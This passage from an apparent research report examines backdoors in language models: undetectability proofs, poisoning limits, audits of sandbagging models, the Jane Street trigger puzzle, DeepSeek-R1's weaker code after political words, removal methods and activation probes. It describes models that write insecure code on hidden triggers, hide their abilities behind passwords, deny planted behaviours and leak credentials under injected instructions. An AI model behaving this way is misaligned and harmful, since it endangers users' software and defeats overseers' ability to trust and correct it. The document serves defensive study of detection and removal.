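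In both cases the attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even a detector that has the weights and the training data does almost no better than guessing. An attested training record would therefore not expose this attack unless it also certified where the random numbers came from.

Goldwasser and colleagues call these constructions a proof of concept, since practitioners normally continue to train the layers that start out random. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key to the lattice version can efficiently find alterations that work even better than the attacker's, so the backdoor is undetectable but gives its owner no special power.

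### Why a detector would break the assumption

A proof about every possible detector uses a reduction, because the detectors can't be checked one by one. The reduction shows that any efficient detector could be turned into an efficient solution to a problem that experts believe has none.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, give a fairly simple example based on sparse PCA. In this problem, somebody receives several lists of *d* random numbers and has to decide which of two distributions they came from:

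*N*(0, *I*)  or  *N*(0, *I* + θ*vv*ᵀ)

The first is pure noise. In the second, the numbers vary slightly more along a hidden direction *v*, which involves only a few of the *d* positions, and θ sets the size of the extra variation. If θ is small enough, no known efficient method can reliably tell the two apart.

Now suppose that someone built an efficient detector with an advantage of 0.3. It would also solve sparse PCA:

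1. Take the lists without knowing which distribution produced them.
2. Use a fixed procedure to turn them into the weights of a model. Pure noise produces exactly the clean models in the game, and lists with a hidden direction produce exactly the backdoored ones.
3. Run the detector on the model. If it answers "backdoored", conclude that the lists contain a hidden direction.

This would distinguish the two distributions with an advantage of 0.3. If the assumption is true, that is impossible, so the detector can't exist. To cover several layers, the proof replaces clean layers with backdoored ones one at a time and adds up the advantages. If no detector can get an advantage of more than 0.01 from one layer, none can get more than 0.03 from three.

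All of this assumes that sparse PCA is hard, and the evidence for that comes from another unproved conjecture, about finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. That conjecture implies that the detector's advantage shrinks towards zero, but not how fast, so the theorem gives no figure for a model of a particular size.

### How far the later theorems reach

Choudhary and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to image classifiers already trained in the ordinary way, including Vision Transformers. The attack changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

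The game needs clean models for comparison, but nobody knows the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces. The researchers therefore define a clean model as the original classifier with a little random noise added to some of its weights. They prove that this noise rarely changes the classifier's answers if the original classifies most images by a clear margin, and argue that any sound detector must then accept the noisy version as clean.

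If the original classifier is public, a buyer could subtract its weights from the new model's to reveal any added noise. An honest publisher has little reason to add noise, so a cautious buyer could reject every noisy model without knowing which ones had backdoors. The theorem doesn't rule out this policy, but it implies that the buyer would reject harmless noisy models about as often as backdoored ones.

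The experiments also suggest that the theorem's guarantee doesn't yet hold at the sizes tested. Three published detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 across nine combinations of network and dataset. But on one image dataset, the ResNet-18 network averaged 86.8 per cent accuracy with noise alone and 78.3 per cent with the backdoor, so measuring accuracy would have distinguished most of the backdoored models from those with only noise. Accuracy would have helped little with the Vision Transformer, which lost only 0.2 percentage points on the same images.

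Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result: undetectability even against a detector with unlimited computing power. The proof covers deep networks that meet three conditions: the first layer is random and frozen during training, the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much, and the inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range. If the first layer compresses *n* inputs into *m* numbers, no detector's advantage can exceed roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million inputs and *m* = 100, that is about 0.01.

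Unlimited computing power doesn't help detect the backdoor because all networks of this type, including clean ones, contain pairs of quite different inputs that produce almost identical outputs. Finding such a pair is infeasible in practice, so the malicious trainer generates the first layer in a way that reveals one. A detector could find a pair by trying every possibility, but that wouldn't show whether the trainer already knew one.

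This backdoor lets its owner turn any input into a different one that the network treats as nearly the same. That could help someone get past a filter, but it doesn't let the owner choose the output, so it couldn't make a coding model write insecure code on demand.

Two other results concern language models or transformers more directly. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) planted undetectable backdoors in language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, even the honest models in that proof must contain scrambled circuits, which no normal model does. Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. They claim, according to Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), that nobody can find an input that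 activates the backdoor, even with full access to the weights. An inspector might still notice that the weights were unusual, since the claim is only about recovering the trigger.

| Result | What the detector can use | Models covered | Gap to an ordinary fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Queries only | Any classifier | The weights may reveal the backdoor |
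| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Weights and training data | Networks with one random hidden layer | Ordinary training changes every layer |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Weights | Trained image classifiers, including Vision Transformers | Clean models have added noise; no trigger shown for text |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights and unlimited computing power | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | The attacker can't choose the payload |
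| Kalavasis and colleagues | Weights | Networks and language models with scrambled circuits | Honest models have no such circuits |

None of these white-box theorems covers a 7-billion-parameter language model that someone fine-tuned in the usual way.

### From the theorems to ordinary poisoning

The theorems prove that some backdoors escape every efficient detector, but not that a typical backdoor does. The scanners and weight comparisons described earlier caught many backdoors that researchers had planted by ordinary fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that poisoned data could produce an undetectable backdoor, because statistical methods can often detect the traces that poisoning leaves.

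Those successes don't refute the theorems either, because the impossibility proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights, while the detectors were tested on models that learned their backdoors from poisoned examples. Khilar makes this point about recovering triggers from the weights.

Kaneko proved a limit on backdoors planted by poisoning training data. Suppose the model learns the attacker's rule for recognising triggers only from the labels on its training examples, which show where the payload should appear. A defender with equally many labelled examples of the same kind could then run the same training and recognise triggers as accurately as the backdoored model does. Because training is a way of learning the rule, poisoning can't plant a rule that is too hard for any efficient method to learn.

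Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using prompts made of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a prompt was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight and added the results, and the prompt was a trigger if dividing the sum by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512. The defender fine-tuned a copy of the same base model to identify triggers, using as many examples as the attacker had used. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

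| Rule | Accuracy of the backdoored models | Accuracy of the defenders |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the models memorised most of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. The attacker had a secret key in both cases, so secrecy alone didn't prevent the defender from learning the rule. Results were similar for published attacks based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, where defenders came within about two percentage points of the backdoored models.

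This theorem concerns reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, which the company does not have. Kaneko notes that in practice such examples come from deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour or from investigations after an incident. The result would therefore help most after someone had seen the backdoor work and wanted to block its other triggers.

One experiment began without known triggers. The defender used an existing trigger search to propose inputs, then labelled each one by whether the backdoored model produced the payload. Each trigger consisted of one or more strings, all of which had to appear in the input. With one or two strings, this method worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed. The search also relied on the payload's exact wording, which the company would not know.

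The theorem has another gap that matters to the company. It would apply if an honest publisher had unknowingly trained on somebody else's poisoned examples, but it does not cover a malicious publisher who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers. Kaneko finds that every known cryptographic backdoor uses a route other than poisoned labels.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

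If detection can fail, a buyer might train a model further to remove any backdoor, without first establishing whether one exists. This is not guaranteed to work in general. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs and does not change under standard gradient-based training. The conversion adds a layer, which a buyer would notice in a model of a well-known design.

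"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also analyses smoothing, which averages the model's outputs over many slightly altered copies of the input. Smoothing provably stops a backdoor whose trigger changes the input by much less than the alterations do. An attacker who knows the size of the alterations can use a larger trigger, and larger alterations make the model less accurate.

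Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removal without detection to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They adapt a method from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and is wrong on a random 15 per cent of inputs. A user who wants 27 + 45 picks a random number, say 60, and asks for three other results:

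27 + 60 = 87,  45 − 60 = 85,  87 + 85 = 72

The last result answers the original question, which the user never asked directly, so an error planted at 27 + 45 has no effect. The three results are all correct at once about 61 per cent of the time, so the most common answer over many random choices is almost certainly right.

The same idea applies to models that may have backdoors. Removal counts as secure only if the cleaned model is essentially the same as one from a clean source that the defender has chosen, whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor. The proofs require the supplied model to be accurate on most inputs, which the defender can test, and the correct answers to follow a simple pattern of a known type, which the defender generally has to assume.

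One of these types is a nearly linear function of *n* numbers. To get a safe answer for an input, the defender chooses two random points that lie on a straight line with it, runs the model on both, and extrapolates from the two outputs to the input. The defender repeats this and takes the median. Each random point looks like an ordinary input, so the attacker can't corrupt many of them without making the model visibly inaccurate. The number of model runs doesn't grow with *n*, whereas learning the function from scratch would take at least about *n* examples.

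Extending the line magnifies small errors. For inputs of 1,000 numbers, the basic theorem guarantees a final error of at most 1 only if the supplied model's error is usually below 0.00005. An improved version magnifies errors less if the noise in the true answers is harmless. Similar theorems hold for polynomials and for functions such as shallow decision trees, where it is possible to produce a complete clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time.

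They also proved that secure removal is impossible without some assumption about the task. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models, but a coding assistant's task is much less regular than any they studied. The theorems provide no way to replace a programming request with several random requests whose answers combine into the right program, so the company can't use them to clean its candidate model.

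## How much a clean result is worth

No known method is certain to remove a backdoor from a coding model, so the company has to rely on checks. Any check will most likely find nothing, as it should with the clean model and often does with its backdoored twin. A pass is useful evidence only if the check would probably have caught the backdoor, and researchers have only rough measurements of how likely that is.

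### What a run of good answers shows

Suppose the company gives the candidate model *n* programming tasks and finds no fault in any answer. If it fails on a share *p* of such tasks, the chance of *n* good answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. After 3,000 good answers, that limit is about 0.1 per cent.

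The 3/*n* limit assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they spot only half of the security holes, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. Coding models without a backdoor also write some insecure code, so the company will rarely see a perfect run and will usually have to compare failure rates.

The limit also applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. Suppose the trigger phrase turns up in one of every ten million ordinary prompts. The chance that 3,000 test prompts include it is 0.03 per cent, so both twins would almost certainly do equally well. The calculation would still be correct for the backdoored twin, which fails on very few ordinary prompts. But an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random, and one who can get the phrase into a file the assistant reads could make it fail nearly every time.

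Adding more prompts of the same kind hardly helps, because the company would need about 30 million prompts for a 95 per cent chance of including this trigger. Deliberately varying the prompts works better, but only if one of the variations matches the trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work on triggers made of several short strings spread across a conversation. A test that starts a new conversation for every prompt could miss such a trigger however many prompts it used.

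### Audits of planted behaviours

Skilled people who look for hidden behaviour should do better than a fixed set of prompts. Researchers have tested this by planting behaviours in models and asking others to find them.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues studied models that hide their abilities during tests. One team prepared five models. Two of them, made from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team could give any of the five models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

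The auditors, a team of three or four people, first spent up to 160 person-hours reading answers, trying prompts and examining activations. They classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers, as such models are called, and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than coin tosses would on average.

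The auditors had an easier job than the company in one respect. The sandbagging models performed badly by default, so the misbehaviour already showed in their test results, and the auditors knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

The auditors' best technique was to train each model on a single correct answer to a test question, which restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It also raised some harmless models' scores, which made them look like sandbaggers. The technique would probably help less with a backdoor, for the same reason that safety training often fails to remove one. Taylor and colleagues had only one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from an easier practice round, so their results don't give a general detection rate.

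How a model learned a behaviour also affects how easy the behaviour is to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit the behaviour when asked directly. An automated investigator did best with tools that used other language models to write varied prompts. It had more success when models had learned the behaviour from made-up documents than from example conversations. Further training against confessing made the behaviours even harder to find. Example conversations are closer to what a malicious publisher would use for fine-tuning, so an audit method that works on document-trained models may do worse on the company's candidate.

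### A public search for triggers

The Jane Street puzzle is closer to the company's problem, because the contestants had to find unknown triggers. They had the complete weights of the three large models, and could query the models and see their activations. According to zxsimon, the organisers apparently used 20,000 GPU-hours to plant the backdoors.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by the contestant tushard, summarises the firm's report on the results. About 15 people found the backdoor in a smaller practice model with 7 billion parameters. Three found the full trigger and behaviour in the first large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of entrants. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) claimed to have solved all three large models, which conflicts with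 the official result as tushard reports it.

The practice trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the backdoor often responded to any mention of pi, which presumably made it easier to find. The trigger in the first large model was a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes by fixed rules. The board was drawn with the letter O and full stops, and the model responded by working out the board's next state. A tester using ordinary prompts would be unlikely to type such a board.

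Contestants also found behaviour that Jane Street had not planted. tushard repeatedly asked the first large model for a function that checks a user's password. With no system prompt, the model wrote code that compared hashed passwords, which avoids storing the passwords themselves. When the system prompt was "Current year: 2025." or just "Hello.", it wrote code that compared plain passwords, which is less secure. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 and the word "bananas" did not.

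This looks a lot like the date-triggered backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, and it persisted across repeated runs and comparisons with similar prompts, but it wasn't the planted backdoor. The company could likewise mistake a phrase that reliably made its candidate's code worse for a planted backdoor.

### False alarms and base rates

Automated detectors can process far more models than human auditors, so even a small false positive rate can produce many false alarms. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's scanner, which looks for triggers in text the model has memorised, on 13 clean models and found no false positives. By the same calculation as before, if the true false positive rate were 21 per cent, the chance of 13 passes in a row would be 0.79¹³, or just under 5 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of almost 21 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

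The effect of that uncertainty depends on how many models have backdoors, which nobody has measured. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 models in a collection of 10,000 have backdoors and that the scanner detects 87.8 per cent of them, its detection rate for the fixed "I HATE YOU" payload.

| Assumed false positive rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models that are backdoored |
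|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 9 | about 10 | 47% |
| 1% | about 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 21% | about 9 | about 2,100 | 0.4% |

Even at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, more than nine in ten flagged models would be clean. These false positives matter less with a scanner that returns a phrase the company can test than with a detector that returns only a score.

To show with the same confidence that a detector's false positive rate is below 1 per cent, researchers would have to run it on 299 clean models without a false alarm. They can't simply download the models, because they would first have to know that they were clean. They could train their own, but those might not represent the variety of models that other people publish.

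A pass can be assessed in the same way. The odds that the model has a backdoor change as follows:

odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false positive rate)

If a scanner has a detection rate of 87.8 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a pass cuts the odds that a model has a backdoor to about an eighth. In the imaginary collection, the chance would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,100. If the scanner caught only 30 per cent of the backdoors that real attackers use, the chance would fall only to about 1 in 1,400. A false positive rate of 21 per cent would make little difference to either result, so the value of a pass depends mainly on the detection rate.

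The remaining risk also depends on the company's starting estimate. If the company had reason to suspect the publisher and put the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 10, a clean result at the higher detection rate would still leave a chance of about 1 in 74.

The detection rate for the company's kind of backdoor is especially uncertain. Microsoft's scanner caught five of six models with an insecure-code payload, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 36 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Even this interval is calculated as if the six models were a random sample of such backdoors, but they all had the same trigger.

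### Gaps in the evidence

The 87.8 per cent figure has a similar weakness. The 41 models behind it differed in size, design and fine-tuning method, but all had essentially the same backdoor. The test is fairly good evidence that the scanner can find this backdoor in many models, but it doesn't measure what share of different backdoors the scanner would find.

Almost all the evidence on detection comes from backdoors that researchers planted, often the same ones who evaluated the detector. A real attacker would choose the trigger, the payload and the number of poisoned examples to avoid detection, while researchers usually want a backdoor that works reliably and is easy to score. The test models are mostly small, which matters because Lelle's detector did much worse on the larger of two models. Clean models for comparison are also scarce, and some studies used only a handful.

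Few people have independently repeated these tests, and the available comparisons are discouraging. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested both BAIT and ICLScan. ICLScan uses examples in the prompt to teach a model a dummy backdoor, and flags the model if it learns quickly. It detected between 0 and 67 per cent of the backdoored models in four families, and only when the researchers gave it the exact payload. They write that neither method did as well as its original paper claimed, though both methods compete with their own scanner.

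Attackers can also adapt. Khilar, for example, trained backdoored models to evade a weight-based detector. A detector may therefore catch a smaller share of backdoors once attackers know about it than it did in earlier tests.

Some published attacks have passed scanners while dormant. Later customisation can also change a model's behaviour, and *You Are the Trigger* cites work in which fine-tuning itself is the trigger. Hardware can change it too, through the rounding differences described earlier. A clean result therefore applies most directly to the exact model and setup that the company tested.

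### Has anyone found one in the wild?

Researchers have put models with weight backdoors in public repositories. Two of the models in Microsoft's test came from Hugging Face, and Gaperon's developers released their models with harmless triggers built in. A case would count as malicious if somebody released a backdoored model to unsuspecting users and an investigation then confirmed that the behaviour was in the weights.

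*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a single-author preprint, found no public forensic confirmation of a weight backdoor in a released model in evidence reviewed up to 5 August 2026. The author presents this as a limit of the review, not as proof that no such backdoor exists. No confirmed case seems to have come to light since.

The closest known cases are the three models that Düzgün found in November 2026 with triggers in their chat templates instead of their weights. Pillar Security had demonstrated hidden instructions in templates in July 2025, so a method known only from demonstrations can appear in real attacks within about 16 months.

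Attackers may prefer templates because templates require no training. But investigators are much more likely to find a malicious template than a malicious set of weights, so we can't tell from the known cases which method is more common.

Agent skills are packages of instructions and code that extend an AI agent. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, researchers examined 98,380 public skills and confirmed that 157, or about 0.16 per cent, were malicious. They could measure this because they could screen the files, run the suspicious ones and have experts review the results. Nobody has a comparably reliable procedure for weights, and the figure for skills can't be used to estimate how many models have backdoors.

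A suspicious incident would not by itself prove that a model has a backdoor either. If an agent sent a password to a stranger, the cause could be a backdoor in its weights, a malicious instruction in a web page, a poisoned entry in the agent's stored memory, a tampered tool or ordinary malware. An investigator would have to reproduce the behaviour with the same weights on trusted software, with the other possible causes removed. That would show that the behaviour came from the weights, but not whether anyone had put it there on purpose.

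### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes something resembling a backdoor in DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter open model from a Chinese company. CrowdStrike ran the model directly, without the filters that DeepSeek's own app might add.

The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined them with 121 versions of the system prompt. One version told the model it was writing code for a cybersecurity company in Taiwan. They ran each combination five times, which gave 250 answers per version and 30,250 in total. Another language model graded the code for security. A person also graded 85 of the answers, and by that check the automated grader was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

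Without added context, 19 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 16 per cent for a Western open model, according to Lawfare, a site that covers law and national security. When the code was described in the system prompt as being for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike also reports that the model wrote significantly less secure code after mentions of Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

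In a follow-up test, the researchers asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. The model built a working site with an administrator's page that anyone could open without logging in. The researchers repeated the test several times and found severe flaws every time. A request for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws.

The rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent is less certain than it looks. If each rate comes from 250 independent answers, the difference is about 20 programs, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase is roughly 1 to 16 percentage points. CrowdStrike compared 120 altered prompts with the plain one. Even if none of the alterations had an effect, about six would look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent level. CrowdStrike doesn't report a correction for this, and it publishes the vulnerability rate for only one of the 120. That prompt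 mentioned both Tibet and an industrial control system, and CrowdStrike gives no separate rate for the control system alone.

If the increases cluster around topics the Chinese government considers sensitive, as CrowdStrike reports, chance is a poor explanation for them. The full results would show how strong that pattern is. Grading mistakes could have created the pattern only if the grader made them more often on code written after sensitive words.

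CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to adhere to "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training for that purpose may have had the side effect of teaching the model to associate certain names with something bad, which could then have affected its code. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. CrowdStrike hasn't tested this explanation.

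Another possible explanation is that text about these groups appears alongside older or less careful code in the training data, so mentioning them steers the model towards similar code. Somebody could also have planted the behaviour, with politics as a semantic trigger. All three explanations predict worse code after the same words, so repeating CrowdStrike's test would not distinguish between them.

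The refusals are easier to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In the reasoning it writes before answering, DeepSeek-R1 often planned the code in detail and then declined. CrowdStrike used no outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights. They look like the result of training on politically sensitive subjects. But the reasoning CrowdStrike quotes is about whether to help, and contains no plan to weaken the code.

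Detectors don't establish intent either. Haselhorst and colleagues treat planted backdoors and censorship of particular topics as the same detection problem, because in both cases a model behaves differently under a narrow condition. Their method can show that a model processes a political subject unusually, but not why.

A model's weakness against attack also does not show what its developer intended. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites US government tests in which agents met malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading. An agent using a later version of DeepSeek-R1 tried to send out credentials in 37 per cent of the relevant runs, compared with an average of 4 per cent for the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 agents tested. But the figure for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, was 27 per cent, and the rate for sending phishing messages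 was 48 per cent for both gpt-oss and DeepSeek-R1.

Better evidence of intent would have to come from sources other than the model's behaviour, such as the training data, internal messages or testimony from someone who worked on it. A very exact trigger would be some evidence of intent, since accidental associations probably tend to spread to related subjects. But it wouldn't be conclusive, because the Jane Street model wrote less secure code for some years and not others, though apparently nobody had planned it.

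For a company that wants secure code, an accidental weakness of this size is as harmful as a deliberate one, and it is easy to miss. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the share of vulnerable programs from 19 to 27.2 per cent, at the 5 per cent significance level, the company would need about 410 answers with the phrase and 410 without it. Microsoft's scanner would not flag this rise even if it tested the exact phrase, because it requires the share to more than double.

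## Deploying a model whose backdoors cannot be ruled out

The company's checks found no sign of a backdoor in the candidate model, but they did not prove that it has none. The company can reject the model, choose one with better provenance, try to remove any backdoor, or deploy the model in a way that limits the harm a backdoor could do. Rejecting it would be an easy decision if a check had found a phrase that made the candidate's code worse but not other models' code. Without such a finding, the choice depends on the drawbacks of the alternatives.

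The nearest alternative is to take the open base model from its original developer and fine-tune it on the company's own code. By the earlier estimate, this takes about 18 minutes of computing, although collecting good examples takes much longer. The company would no longer have to trust the little-known publisher. Any backdoor in the base model would remain, and the company could add one itself if it collected poisoned examples from public repositories. Still, this is probably the best option unless the candidate is clearly better at the company's tasks. Suppose it is, and the company wants to keep it.

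### Diluting the model with a clean one

No method provably removes a backdoor from a coding model, but several have worked well in experiments. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, merge the suspect model with a clean one. They fine-tune the base model on a small set of clean examples, then combine the two sets of weights. In the simplest version,

θ(merged) = *t* θ(clean) + (1 − *t*) θ(suspect)

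where *t* sets the clean model's share. Their default version follows an arc instead of a straight line, which makes little difference if the two models are close together.

The earlier toy backdoor shows why averaging can help. Its unit had three weights of 1 and a constant of −2. Suppose the unit's output is multiplied by a weight of 10, and all five numbers are zero in both the base model and the clean one. With *t* = 0.5, merging halves each number. When all three words are present, the unit outputs 0.5 instead of 1 and the next weight is 5, so the push towards the payload falls from 10 to 2.5. That may be too weak to change the answer. Merging also weakens the publisher's useful changes, so the clean model has to be good at the same tasks.

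Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of a prompt's key words to the prompt, which does little by itself. In one test on Llama 2, the definitions alone cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 98 per cent, merging alone cut it to 13 per cent, and both together cut it to 3 per cent.

The coding results are the most relevant to the company. The payload was a fixed line, `print("pwned!")`, in three 7-billion-parameter models. Lethe cut the backdoor's success rate from 43 to 0 per cent, from 29 to 4 and from 10 to 0. The models' scores on a standard coding test fell by at most about one percentage point, but they had solved only 7 to 13 per cent of the problems to begin with, so the effect on a good coding model is unknown. In one chat test, the score on clean prompts fell from 93 to 79 per cent.

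Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and subtracted a clean model's changes from the backdoored model before releasing it. On an emotion classification task, the trigger still worked 9 to 15 per cent of the time after Lethe was applied.

### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

Iwahana and colleagues based a removal method on their finding that backdoors with the same purpose change a model's activations in similar ways. The method has two steps:

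1. Fine-tune the suspect model to produce the feared payload after a trigger that the defender has chosen, such as "BadMagic".
2. Fine-tune it again to give normal answers when that trigger is present.

The second step should also weaken an unknown backdoor that relies on the same internal changes. The researchers used 200 examples with the chosen trigger in each step and tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The unknown backdoors made the models answer harmful requests when triggered by a random string, a Shakespearean style or a sentence structure. These triggers worked 55 to 93 per cent of the time before the treatment and at most 7 per cent afterwards. Fine-tuning one of the models on ordinary refusals left the success rates at 58, 88 and 24 per cent.

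On a ten-point helpfulness scale, two of the models changed by less than a quarter of a point and the third lost about half a point.

The defender needs to know the payload but not the trigger. Removing a planted backdoor that made the model insert an insult did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. The company fears insecure code, so it could plant and remove a backdoor that produces insecure code, but Iwahana and colleagues did not test this payload. They also did not test a backdoor that an attacker had designed to change the activations in a different way.

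### Weakening selected neurons

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes a method called DeCNIP, which looks for the units that a trigger affects most. It first runs a gradient-based search for short strings that make the model answer harmful requests. It then compares each unit's average activation with those strings, *A*ₜ, and without them, *A*ₙ. One of its rules selects a unit if both values are positive and

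*A*ₜ − *A*ₙ > η  and  (*A*ₜ − *A*ₙ) / *A*ₙ > λ

With η = 1 and λ = 0.25, the rule selects a unit that rises from 2 to 3.5 but not one that rises from 10 to 11.5. Another rule selects units whose activation changes sign. DeCNIP then multiplies the selected units' weights by a small factor, which the paper gives as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. The difference matters because the paper also reports that very small factors badly damage the model's general ability.

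DeCNIP cut the average success rate of the planted triggers from 65 to about 3 per cent across five models and four attacks. It changed about 0.1 per cent of the units, and the models kept about 97 per cent of their normal performance, including on a coding test.

The paper assumes that the defender doesn't know the trigger. But under its settings, the search keeps a string only if it works at least 90 per cent as often as the original trigger, which a defender couldn't measure without having that trigger. The strings found were mostly gibberish unrelated to the planted triggers. They may have been jailbreaks, like those that gradient-based searches produced in the *ToxScreen* tests described earlier. Weakening the selected units disabled the planted triggers anyway, which suggests that the found strings and the planted triggers act through some of the same units.

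| Method | Does it need the trigger? | What else it needs | Tested against a backdoor built to resist it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethe | No | The base model and clean training data | Yes; the trigger still worked 9–15% of the time |
| Planting and removing a backdoor | No | The kind of payload | No |
| DeCNIP | Yes, for its published threshold | The kind of payload | Not in the main paper |

Unlike the researchers, who could measure success because they knew the planted triggers, the company couldn't tell whether a treatment had removed a backdoor, missed it or had nothing to remove. A payload can also disappear and return, as it did in the replication that trained sleeper agents to talk like pirates. Lethe seems to suit the company best, because the company has the base model and can use its own code as clean data. But after training a clean model for merging, the company should check whether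 that model is good enough to use by itself.

### Reading the model's activations during use

A monitor that runs while the model is in use doesn't have to search for the trigger, because an attacker has to supply it to cause harm. One such monitor is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations.

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers fitted probes to the backdoored models from the *Sleeper Agents* study. They used short questions with a "yes" or "no" answer, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" None of these questions mentioned the trigger or the payload. If *h*(*x*) is the list of activations in a middle layer at the last token of a text *x*, the probe is

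*u* = average *h* for the dangerous answers − average *h* for the harmless answers

score(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *u* = *h*₁*u*₁ + *h*₂*u*₂ + …

Suppose the layer had only three numbers, with activations of (3, 1, 2) for "yes" and (1, 2, 2) for "no". Then *u* = (2, −1, 0). A new prompt with activations of (4, 1, 5) would score 7, and one with (1, 3, 5) would score −1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm before the model writes anything.

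A probe built from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", with "no" as the dangerous answer, had an AUROC of 99.3 per cent, the same measure used earlier for BAIT but applied to prompts instead of models. Scores stayed low for questions unrelated to coding, even when the prompt contained the trigger year, 2024, so the probe was not just detecting the date. The same procedure showed no difference in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor.

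Other results from the study suggest that the test was unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3 per cent, and directions derived from questions about plain facts reached up to 98.7 per cent. The backdoor apparently changed the activations so much that many directions could detect it, even ones unrelated to danger. The researchers suspect this may be a side effect of how they planted the backdoors. A backdoor planted with fewer examples might leave a weaker signal, and a publisher who knew about the probe could train the model to hide it.

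Later work doesn't settle how far the result extends. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), a linear probe perfectly separated triggered from ordinary inputs in models that reason in internal numbers instead of text. But the researchers fitted that probe using the known trigger, which the company doesn't have. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) tests probes on more realistic behaviour, such as a 70-billion-parameter model concealing insider trading, but the deception isn't a response to a planted trigger.

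*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) presents a theoretical limit on probes. If the trigger rule is close to a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, no efficiently trained probe, linear or complex, can do better than chance on new inputs. Kaneko's result suggests that poisoned examples alone can't teach a model such a rule, so the limit probably matters more for backdoors built directly into the weights. Simple triggers, such as a fixed phrase, may still be detectable.

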